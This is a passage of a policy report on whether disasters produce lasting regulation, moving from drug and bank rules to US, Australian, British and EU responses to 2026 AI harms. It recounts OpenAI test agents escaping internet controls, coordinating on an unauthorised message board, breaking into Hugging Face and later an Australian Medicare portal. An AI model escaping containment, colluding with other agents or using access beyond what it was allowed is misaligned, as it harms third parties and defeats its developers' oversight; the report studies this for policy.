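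Peltzman also left safety out of the article and covered it in a longer study. He warned readers to treat his figures as orders of magnitude. His method is based on typical drugs in typical years, so it is poorly suited to valuing protection against a rare disaster like thalidomide.

The government kept the efficacy requirement despite the estimate. According to an essay from the Cato Institute, policymakers and their advisers gave this kind of evaluation an "exceedingly chilly reception". In an article quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Charles Hooper and David Henderson call the 1962 law a second and worse tragedy, which has caused deaths for six decades by keeping useful drugs from being developed. Peltzman's figures do not show this, since they measure money and not deaths. They are strong evidence that the amendments reduced the number of new drugs, and weaker evidence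 that patients lost overall.

### Why drug approval lasted and a bank rule did not

The safety requirement of 1938 and the efficacy requirement of 1962 are still law. Congress has changed the approval process, for example by letting the FDA charge companies fees from 1992 so it could hire more reviewers and decide faster. But a company still cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it.

The Dodd-Frank Act has been less durable. It required the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to apply stricter standards to all banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. These groups had to undergo stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a severe recession, and plan for their own orderly failure. In May 2018, Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion with votes from both parties. The Federal Reserve can still apply stricter standards to groups with at least $100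 billion.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets, below the new threshold but far above the old one. In its own review, the Federal Reserve partly blamed the looser standards and less assertive supervision that followed the 2018 law. But the old rules might not have saved the bank, because it had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and supervisors had been slow to act on problems they knew about.

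It is not clear that the 2018 amendment was industry taking back what it had lost. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the Act is named after, had said that the $50 billion threshold was too low, although he was on the board of a mid-sized bank when Congress raised it. The amendment fits both Romano's theory, which would predict a hasty threshold that later needed correcting, and Coffee's, which would predict a retreat as memories of 2008 faded.

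Some rules last longer partly because they are politically harder to weaken. Ending drug approval would let companies sell medicines that no official had checked, and any later deaths would be easy to blame on the legislators who voted for the change. Raising the bank threshold meant changing a number that few voters had heard of. An approval requirement also takes little political effort to maintain, because a product stays off the market until officials approve it. Bank supervisors have to keep finding problems and insisting that banks fix them, which is harder when business is good and politicians are impatient.

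An agency with its own staff and powers helps in both cases. Its inspectors and lawyers keep working after press coverage fades, and they remember why a rule exists. They can update the details without a new statute. They also have a personal interest in defending the programme, which is why Romano didn't trust agencies to review themselves. Companies may come to value the system too, since official approval reassures customers and keeps out competitors that cannot afford the tests.

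But staff and legal powers are not enough. The agency that supervised offshore drilling before Deepwater Horizon had both, but conflicting duties and a small safety budget kept it weak. A secure source of funds can help. The board that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created to oversee auditors gets its money from fees on listed companies and financial firms, so legislators cannot quietly shrink it by cutting an annual grant. The NRC, which could keep enforcing the changes it made after Three Mile Island, also charges its licensees fees. These features would protect a useless rule just as well as a good one.

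### Rules written after an AI incident

Legislators acting after an AI incident could easily write rules that cover only that kind of incident and miss other risks. If an AI agent escaped from a test and attacked a hospital, they might write detailed rules for test environments and do nothing about models that help people make biological weapons. A broader duty, such as assessing and reporting serious risks, would cover more cases, but it would also be vaguer, so companies could more easily satisfy it with paperwork alone.

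The rules could also be too burdensome. Small developers would probably suffer most, as small listed companies did after 2002, and large developers might gain from having fewer competitors. Some losses would be hard to see because they would be useful products that companies never built. Peltzman's method for measuring such losses would also have the same problem with rare disasters as before. If a rule slightly reduced the chance of a catastrophe, several years of ordinary sales data would show the losses but almost none of the benefit.

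Rapid change in AI strengthens Romano's case for a review date, since a rule written for this year's models may make little sense in four years. It also gives companies an argument for weakening the rule whenever attention is low. A law that covered only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would need regular adjustment as methods improved. As with the bank threshold, a small technical change could exempt most companies, and outsiders might struggle to tell whether it was a sensible correction or a weakening of the law.

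New AI rules might become ineffective even if nobody amended them. A duty to report serious failures does little if the office that receives the reports has five employees and no power to demand more information. Unlike the FDA in 1938, an AI regulator created after an incident would have to recruit its specialists from scratch, competing with the companies it was meant to supervise, before legislators lost interest in paying for them.

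## Did the AI agent break-ins of 2026 change US federal regulation?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out long tasks with little human direction. By 4 December, members of Congress had introduced bills, officials had opened investigations, and six company heads had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. None of these steps was a regulatory upgrade, because none placed a new binding safety duty on developers or gave a regulator a new legal power.

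Only a little over four months had passed since OpenAI disclosed its involvement. The 1938 drug law took nearly twice as long after the first reports of the Elixir deaths, even though most of it was already drafted. The break-in's influence is also easy to overstate, because several measures that people connect with it were under way before it happened.

### The break-in and who investigated it

OpenAI had given the agents very hard cybersecurity problems to test what its models could do, and had used fewer safeguards than it does in its products. The agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and searched other companies' systems for answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, obtained a limited amount of private data and got credentials for the company's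 messaging platform. None of this helped the agents, many of which already had a correct answer and kept going because they wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check how they had found it.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used a shared message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators work for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI.

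OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". The damage was limited to computer systems and data, but the agents had worked together to take dangerous actions that no human directed.

Attribution was unusually clear for an AI incident. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. But OpenAI largely controlled how outsiders learned the details. The three investigators spent a total of six days on its premises, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's chronology runs from May, when an agent first left a message for others, to 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. Congress therefore knew who was responsible, but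 had no full independent account of how the company had let it happen.

### The federal responses in order

The table shows where each response falls on the ladder, from attention and bills (step 1) to a power to approve or halt a product (step 5).

| Date in 2026 | Response | Step | Relation to the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early June | Executive order with a voluntary framework for frontier models | 2 | Earlier |
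| 4 June | Draft of the Great American AI Act | 1 | Earlier |
| 12–30 June | Export order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Effect of step 5, under an existing power | Earlier |
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act | 1 | Core drafted earlier |
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | 1 | Drafted before anyone disclosed the break-in |
| September | Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI | 1 | Direct response |
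| 29 September | White House Accord | 2 | Later, with several possible causes |
| 30 September | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms an investigation of AI companies | 1 | Reportedly began before OpenAI's disclosure |
| 3 November | Democrats win both chambers of Congress | None | One of many influences at most |
| November | House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | 1 | Probably influenced |
| November | Reworking of the FRONTIER Act | 1 | Possibly influenced |

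### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The most forceful federal action of the year came a month before the break-in. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic, another leading developer, a letter about its Fable and Mythos models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says Anthropic now needed a licence to export the models or let any foreign person use them, even an employee. The law firm called this extension of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic disabled access to both models, and the government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

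The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes its letter telling Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required". The department had kept two leading products off the market for 18 days, as a regulator on the fifth step can. But it used an old power over exports against one company and created no lasting duty. Officials were apparently worried about the models' ability to hack, so the government was acting on an expected danger rather than a harm that had happened.

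The order also seemed inconsistent with the administration's stated policy. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for frontier models. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the executive order included an express statement that it created no mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. A developer reading that statement would not have expected the government to block a release that month.

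By late July, Congress therefore faced two problems. No federal law required developers to keep their systems under control, and although the government could already stop a model, it could do so only by stretching a law written for another purpose, in secret and without clear criteria. Anthropic complained about the second problem in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), saying the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process.

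### What the FRONTIER Act would do

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The bill sorts developers into tiers by size, and each tier must meet its own duties and those of the tiers below it. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) and the text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) set out the thresholds and main duties.

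| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish risk assessments with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Those that also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, pay for an independent audit every year, and register with the government |
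| Very large | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period | Hire a licensed outside organisation to judge continuously whether their safeguards are adequate |

An audit of a large developer would check whether the company followed its own plan. For the very largest companies, an outsider would also judge whether the plan was good enough.

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model, including one that a company uses only internally, if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The company could demand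 a hearing and go to court, and ignoring an order could cost it $10 million a day.

This section would also limit the government, because federal officials could use no other authority to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration that wanted to repeat the Fable order would have to give its reasons in writing or act on another ground.

In return for national rules, states would lose the power to impose new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. The summary names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets.

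### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their shorter bill on the same day. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems trained with more than $100 million of computing power. These companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and keep the technical ability to cut off users, suspend a system or shut it down entirely.

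After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder measure. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. Fines would reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an order.

Either bill would bring a regulatory upgrade if Congress passed it, because both contain reporting duties (step 3) and a power to halt a model (step 5). The FRONTIER Act would add audits (step 4).

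### Would either bill have covered the break-in?

The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act said that it addressed the problems behind both the Hugging Face break-in and the Fable order. That is doubtful for the break-in, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a structured test. The bill treats sabotage of a shutdown, concealment, loss of control and certain large harms as incidents only when they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system, or provoking it to misbehave, to find its weaknesses.

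A government lawyer could argue that the test legally ended once the agents left the controlled environment. That reading is sensible, but a company facing a fine of $20 million a day would contest it. The bill also defines covered companies by the systems they offer to customers. The agents behind most of the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally, so it is unclear whether the shutdown duty would apply to such a model.

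The FRONTIER Act fits the incident better. It explicitly covers internal use, and it lists loss of control of a model as a reportable incident even if nobody is harmed. It does not define loss of control, but a large group of agents attacking another company against their developer's wishes would probably qualify.

The 72-hour reporting deadline might have alerted officials some six weeks before the attack if it had applied to what OpenAI noticed in May. OpenAI says that one of its teams noticed an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access, late that month. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand how significant this was. It is unclear whether the May observation would have required a report, because the 72 hours start only when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical incident has occurred. A deadline running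 from 20 July would have changed nothing, since OpenAI announced its role a day after discovering it.

The emergency power would have been much harder to use, because stealing a limited amount of data falls far short of killing 50 people. The Secretary would have had to argue that the same agents might soon do something far worse. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the bill in general because the government would see a lot but could still act only on large events.

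### What the break-in did and did not cause

The two bills appeared two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but their drafting history indicates that most of their contents were not a response to it.

Obernolte and Trahan had released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. The draft already required published safety plans, independent audits and incident reports, and covered internal use of models (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Section-by-Section Summary*). They later split it into separate bills, one of which became the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI had published its own proposal for a federal framework on 2 June (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Obernolte told the Los Angeles Times that the bill had been "a long time in the making" (*This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*).

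The sponsors made the bill stricter between June and July. They cut the ordinary deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours and added the emergency orders, which the June summary does not list. The printed bill carries a drafting stamp of 10:56 a.m. on 22 July, the day after OpenAI's disclosure. The sponsors could have changed the deadline overnight, but it is much less likely that anyone wrote the emergency section in a day, since it sets out two kinds of order, hearings, court review and criminal penalties. The Fable order of June is a more plausible inspiration for that section, although the sponsors did not say so when they announced the bill. One of them, the Democrat Scott Peters, credited advice from researchers, experts and campaigners for improving the draft.

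The AI Kill Switch Act's drafting stamp is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion and eight before OpenAI explained it, so the text cannot have been a reaction to either announcement. Ten days later, however, the sponsors presented the break-in as a main reason to pass the bill and named GPT-5.6 Sol as the model that had escaped (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). OpenAI later said that Sol agents took part but that the unreleased research model drove the attack.

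The break-in gave supporters of existing bills a vivid example. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, called it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Thalidomide gave supporters of Kefauver's drug bill a similar example, and that bill became law within three months.

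Some later proposals drew more on the incident. On 9 September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, citing the Hugging Face incident as an example of what it should prevent. The bill would have the government's standards institute write guidance on tracking and controlling agents. Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy proposed making developers and operators of agents liable for hacking. Both ideas remained at the proposal stage.

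Of the two federal investigations, Hawley's concerned the break-in itself, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The FTC's covers the industry more widely, including Anthropic, and Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that it began before OpenAI disclosed the incident. It could eventually lead to penalties under existing law, but neither investigation created a new duty.

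### Why the bills stalled

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. The number of co-sponsors grew from five to 11 by mid-November. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. The 11 bills in that title came from the same June draft, but they deal with matters such as research funding and education. None had reached the House floor by 17 September.

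Timing was part of the problem, because by mid-September the House had one week of work left before a recess that would last until after the elections. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, and 106 colleagues asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. Johnson had already said AI legislation could not be rushed.

An approaching election helped speed up the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, when voters' pensions were shrinking. In July 2026 the victim was a technology company, few voters lost anything, and Trump opposed binding rules. Members of Congress had recognised the problem and policy proposals were plentiful, but the people who controlled the agenda did not want to act.

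### Who wants binding rules

Trump set out his position on 14 September, two days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever requested rules that would bankrupt them. He has encouraged the industry to police itself, and he sees AI as essential to competition with other countries and to the stock market.

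His question is fair, but companies can have ordinary commercial reasons to want a federal law. A national standard that overrides state law would spare them from following different rules in each state. Established developers could also afford audits more easily than newcomers. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI all agreed with Amodei's call, but it is unclear how much supervision any of them would accept. The wider technology industry is less supportive. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the trade group NetChoice objected that the audits in the June draft could expose trade secrets.

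On 29 September Altman, Amodei, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord with Trump. It provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety. A company that breaks its promise faces no legal penalty, so the accord belongs on the second step. It came after the break-in, but also after the companies' own warnings and months of pressure from Congress, and the timing doesn't show which of these mattered most. The accord may have made a law less urgent, because Trump could point to audits the companies had already agreed to.

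Republicans in Congress do not all share Trump's view. Obernolte, Houchin, Moran and Lawler each backed a bill, and Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working with Democrat Amy Klobuchar to revise a 2023 AI safety bill. But Republican leaders mostly focused on supporting innovation while they ran Congress.

Democrats agree that the country needs binding rules but disagree about how far the rules should go. Trahan and Lieu would let companies keep building more capable models under supervision. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, wants to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Liccardo told Saxena that Congress was repeating the mistake it made with social media, when it waited for documented harm before acting.

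### The midterms and Nvidia

On 3 November the Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an exit poll described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters said AI and data centers were at least a major influence on their vote for Congress.

That figure is weak evidence of how voters view rogue agents, because the question combined two subjects. A voter angry about an electricity bill and one who feared losing control of AI would have given the same answer. Many Americans object to data centers because of their demand for electricity and water, and voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict them. The Senate also moved faster on data centers than on AI safety. On 9 November it voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on permits for large projects that includes protection for electricity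 customers against data-center costs.

Another scandal then took over much of the debate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how reports about the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset widened into an argument about chip sales to China. On 16 November, 18 days after the first report, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centers. Leaders of both parties in the House supported adding further chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

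The interim rule may have been in preparation before the scandal. It also limits who can use advanced chips and places no safety duty on American developers, so it is not the kind of regulatory upgrade the break-in might have prompted. The Commerce Department already had authority over chip exports and could tighten a rule by itself, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could after Three Mile Island. But no department had equivalent authority to make AI developers contain their agents.

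Two developments in November were more closely connected to the break-in. More than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. One of its tasks will be to quickly find out what happened when an AI system malfunctions and advise Congress on a response, a job that nobody clearly had in July. Trahan also began reworking the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her new version would widen incident reporting, add audits of AI systems that help build new models, and override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

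The last change would make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed, rather than a maximum. It would please Democrats who do not want to lose stricter state laws, but it would remove much of what companies and Republicans hoped to gain from the bill. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. The election and the break-in may have made a stricter bill possible in the House while making a bipartisan one harder to achieve.

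### What was law on 4 December 2026

On that day no federal statute placed a general safety duty on the developers of frontier models. Federal law did not require them to publish a safety plan, admit outside auditors or report that they had lost control of a model, and no official had a power designed to halt a dangerous model. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) had described AI in July as subject to state laws and general-purpose statutes, which was still accurate. Hacking laws, consumer protection laws and export controls applied to AI companies, as they had before the break-in.

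AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (4 December 2026) reported that Congress had still not agreed on the core of a final bill. The two hearings AP reported from that week, one of them private, were about Nvidia. At the start of December, the proposed additions to the defence bill concerned chip exports, and they were not yet law either.

### Prospects for 2027

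Bills that Congress has not passed by early January expire, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress. The sponsors will have some advantages over those of July 2026. The text is already written, Democrats will choose the committee chairs and control the schedule, and 64% of Americans told an AP-NORC poll in September that AI was developing too fast. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, told AP that she saw "real dealmaking potential", partly because new state laws were putting pressure on Congress.

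Most bills, however, need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Trump will also still be president, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, that would mean 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Some Republicans supported the FRONTIER Act in 2026, but far fewer than that.

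Democrats could instead look for a bill that Trump would sign. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested to AP that they build on the legislative framework the White House published in March. That framework is mostly about children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and training, so a compromise based on it could easily leave out catastrophic risk. Democrats also have to settle their disputes over state laws and over whether a new committee should handle AI. Some incoming committee leaders oppose a new committee because they would lose influence.

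Even a quick agreement would take time to have any effect. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gives large developers a year from enactment to publish their safety plans and arrange their first audits. If Congress passed it in April 2027, those duties would begin in April 2028, 21 months after the agents broke into Hugging Face.

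## Which AI harms have changed the law in US states and other countries?

The Hugging Face break-in did not change US federal law, but other AI harms have changed the law. Most of the changes followed harm to people the public could name or picture, such as teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, or women and girls shown in fake nude images. After AI agents broke into government websites in 2026, Australia and the United Kingdom announced plans, but neither had passed a law imposing a new duty on frontier developers by 4 December.

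### Chatbots and self-harm

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to an invented character on Character.AI, a chatbot service. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In January 2025 Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in the California legislature, and Garcia campaigned for it. In August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died in April, sued OpenAI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

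The law covers "companion chatbots", which can meet a user's social needs through human-like conversation. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. They must also have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referring users at risk to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. From July 2027, operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. People harmed by a violation can sue. These duties belong on the third and fourth steps of the ladder, but they apply to only one kind of product.

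California's law took longer than the seven weeks between the Raine lawsuit and Newsom's signature. Padilla had introduced the bill before Adam Raine died, and Newsom signed it almost 20 months after Setzer's death. New York had already passed its own rules for AI companions in May 2025, and they took effect that November.

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have kept children from using any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom thought it might amount to a complete ban for minors. The deaths helped to pass requirements for warnings and safety procedures, but not the measure that would have cost companies the most. Thalidomide similarly did not help Kefauver's patent proposal pass. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal responded to the same kind of harm with a bill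 to ban AI companions for minors, which is a first-step response.

### Images made with Grok

At the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, according to 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026), a Hungarian news report. One showed Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. X announced restrictions in January.

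The British government could respond quickly because Parliament had already passed a data law in 2025 that made it a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent. Ministers had not yet brought that section into force, and did so in early February 2026, about a month after the scandal began. In December 2025, shortly before the scandal, the government had also announced a plan to outlaw nudification tools, which produce fake nudes from ordinary photographs. The offence that took effect in February applies to the people who make the images and places no duty on AI developers, so it isn't a regulatory upgrade.

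The European Union (EU) went further and banned the AI systems themselves. Some press accounts present the ban as a direct result of the Grok scandal. HuffPost Greece's *Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση* (2026) says the case led the member states and the European Parliament to revise the law. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying a Politico report, says the ban followed international outrage.

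The official steps suggest that the Grok scandal played a smaller role. Parliament called for action against nudification apps in a resolution on protecting minors online in November 2025, as 444 notes, over a month before the scandal. That same month, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's AI Act, without any such ban. Parliament added one to its negotiating position in March 2026, after the scandal, and the EU approved the revision in May. The scandal was probably the main reason this law included a ban, but Parliament already wanted something like it. Without the Omnibus already under negotiation, a ban would almost certainly have taken longer.

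The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, about 11 months after the scandal. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), nobody may sell or use an AI system in the EU that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The law firm TaylorWessing, quoted by 444, thinks the ban could also cover an ordinary image generator if users can predictably make such images with it and it lacks adequate protection. On that reading, the ban works like a safety standard (step 4) for general-purpose products. It keeps apps built for undressing people off the market, as a regulator at step 5 could.

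Enforcement started slowly. UA.News reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible on the ban's first day in December, though one day is too short to judge a law. The Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta that day what they were doing about such apps, but its guidelines on the ban were still a draft. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the national authorities that the AI Act requires, 15 months after the deadline.

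The United States had legislated on fake nudes before the Grok scandal. In October 2023 a classmate made fake nude images of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old Texas girl. Her case became a leading example for the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025 even though the federal government opposed general AI rules. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It also gives the FTC a new power to enforce the removal duty.

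### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

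OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed a public address for reporting security flaws, and officials noticed the message the following afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email. By then, nearly three months had passed since the breach, although OpenAI had known about it for only about four weeks before sending the email.

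By 6 October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five Australian government websites. That day its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) explains that the company found the Australian breaches because it had begun reviewing old training incidents after the Hugging Face break-in. Without that break-in, Australia might have had nothing to respond to.

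OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the direct implications as minor. But Medicare is a trusted public institution, and the breach dominated the Australian news. Much of the anger was about the delay, which exposed a gap in the law. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged at the hearing that they could choose whether to report such a breach, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. Both said they would welcome a legal duty to report. Government sources also thought it unlikely that OpenAI had broken Australian law, which became an argument for making a rule.

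### Australia's plan

On 12 October the inquiry's committee wrote to Albanese with early advice. It cited the Medicare breach and recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). On 10 November Albanese announced that the government would legislate. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what frontier companies operating in Australia would have to do:

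- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluation;
- report incidents rapidly to the government;
- maintain and publish a safety and security framework;
- adapt when standards and rules change.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. One is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that did not take reasonable steps to prevent harm caused by their models (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

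If Parliament passed all this, Australia would have binding rules on the third and fourth steps for frontier developers in general, a major change from the National AI Plan of December 2025. But the announcement came without a draft bill, a start date or a threshold for which companies it covers, so on 4 December the response was still on the first step.

The breach was only one cause, since Parliament had created the committee in August, before the government knew about the Medicare incident, and Albanese had announced a new AI office earlier in the year. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, a Russian report that relays Australia's ABC, describes the government's plans in September. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said the government intended to introduce a bill on AI safety standards and data centres by the end of 2026 and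 pass it early in 2027. He believed the breach had confirmed that the government's priorities were right.

By November, however, the government planned to introduce its AI legislation in 2027, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The breach probably made the planned law stricter, especially on reporting and penalties, but there is no sign that it sped the law up. Adding a regulator and possible new offences may even have helped delay it.

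The committee's final report added 46 recommendations, which have no legal force. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) describes a proposal to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to AI companies. Companies that train their models abroad could meet the requirement through a network of national safety institutes. This option matters because Australia can pressure developers mainly through access to its market. A developer with no business there could ignore Australian rules, yet its agents could still reach an Australian website.

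### Britain considers its options

In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. On 12 October, the government responded to the wider alarm about AI agents in a statement to the House of Commons, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). Narayan said Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage their own risks. He announced a specialist team for serious incidents involving AI agents and said the government would consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, could better protect essential services.

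Some coverage made this sound more definite than it was. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that the bill would be amended, including on reporting serious incidents and near misses. But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found "no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, she also pointed out that a reporting duty might apply only to operators of essential services, who would be the victims of an attack. Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go.

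Britain's voluntary approach had meanwhile shown a weakness unrelated to rogue agents. The country's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, but the Trump administration had blocked access for testers outside the United States. Testing had resumed by October. On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in British law. Among them are the lack of a statutory power to access models, of mandatory incident reporting and of a power to stop a dangerous system.

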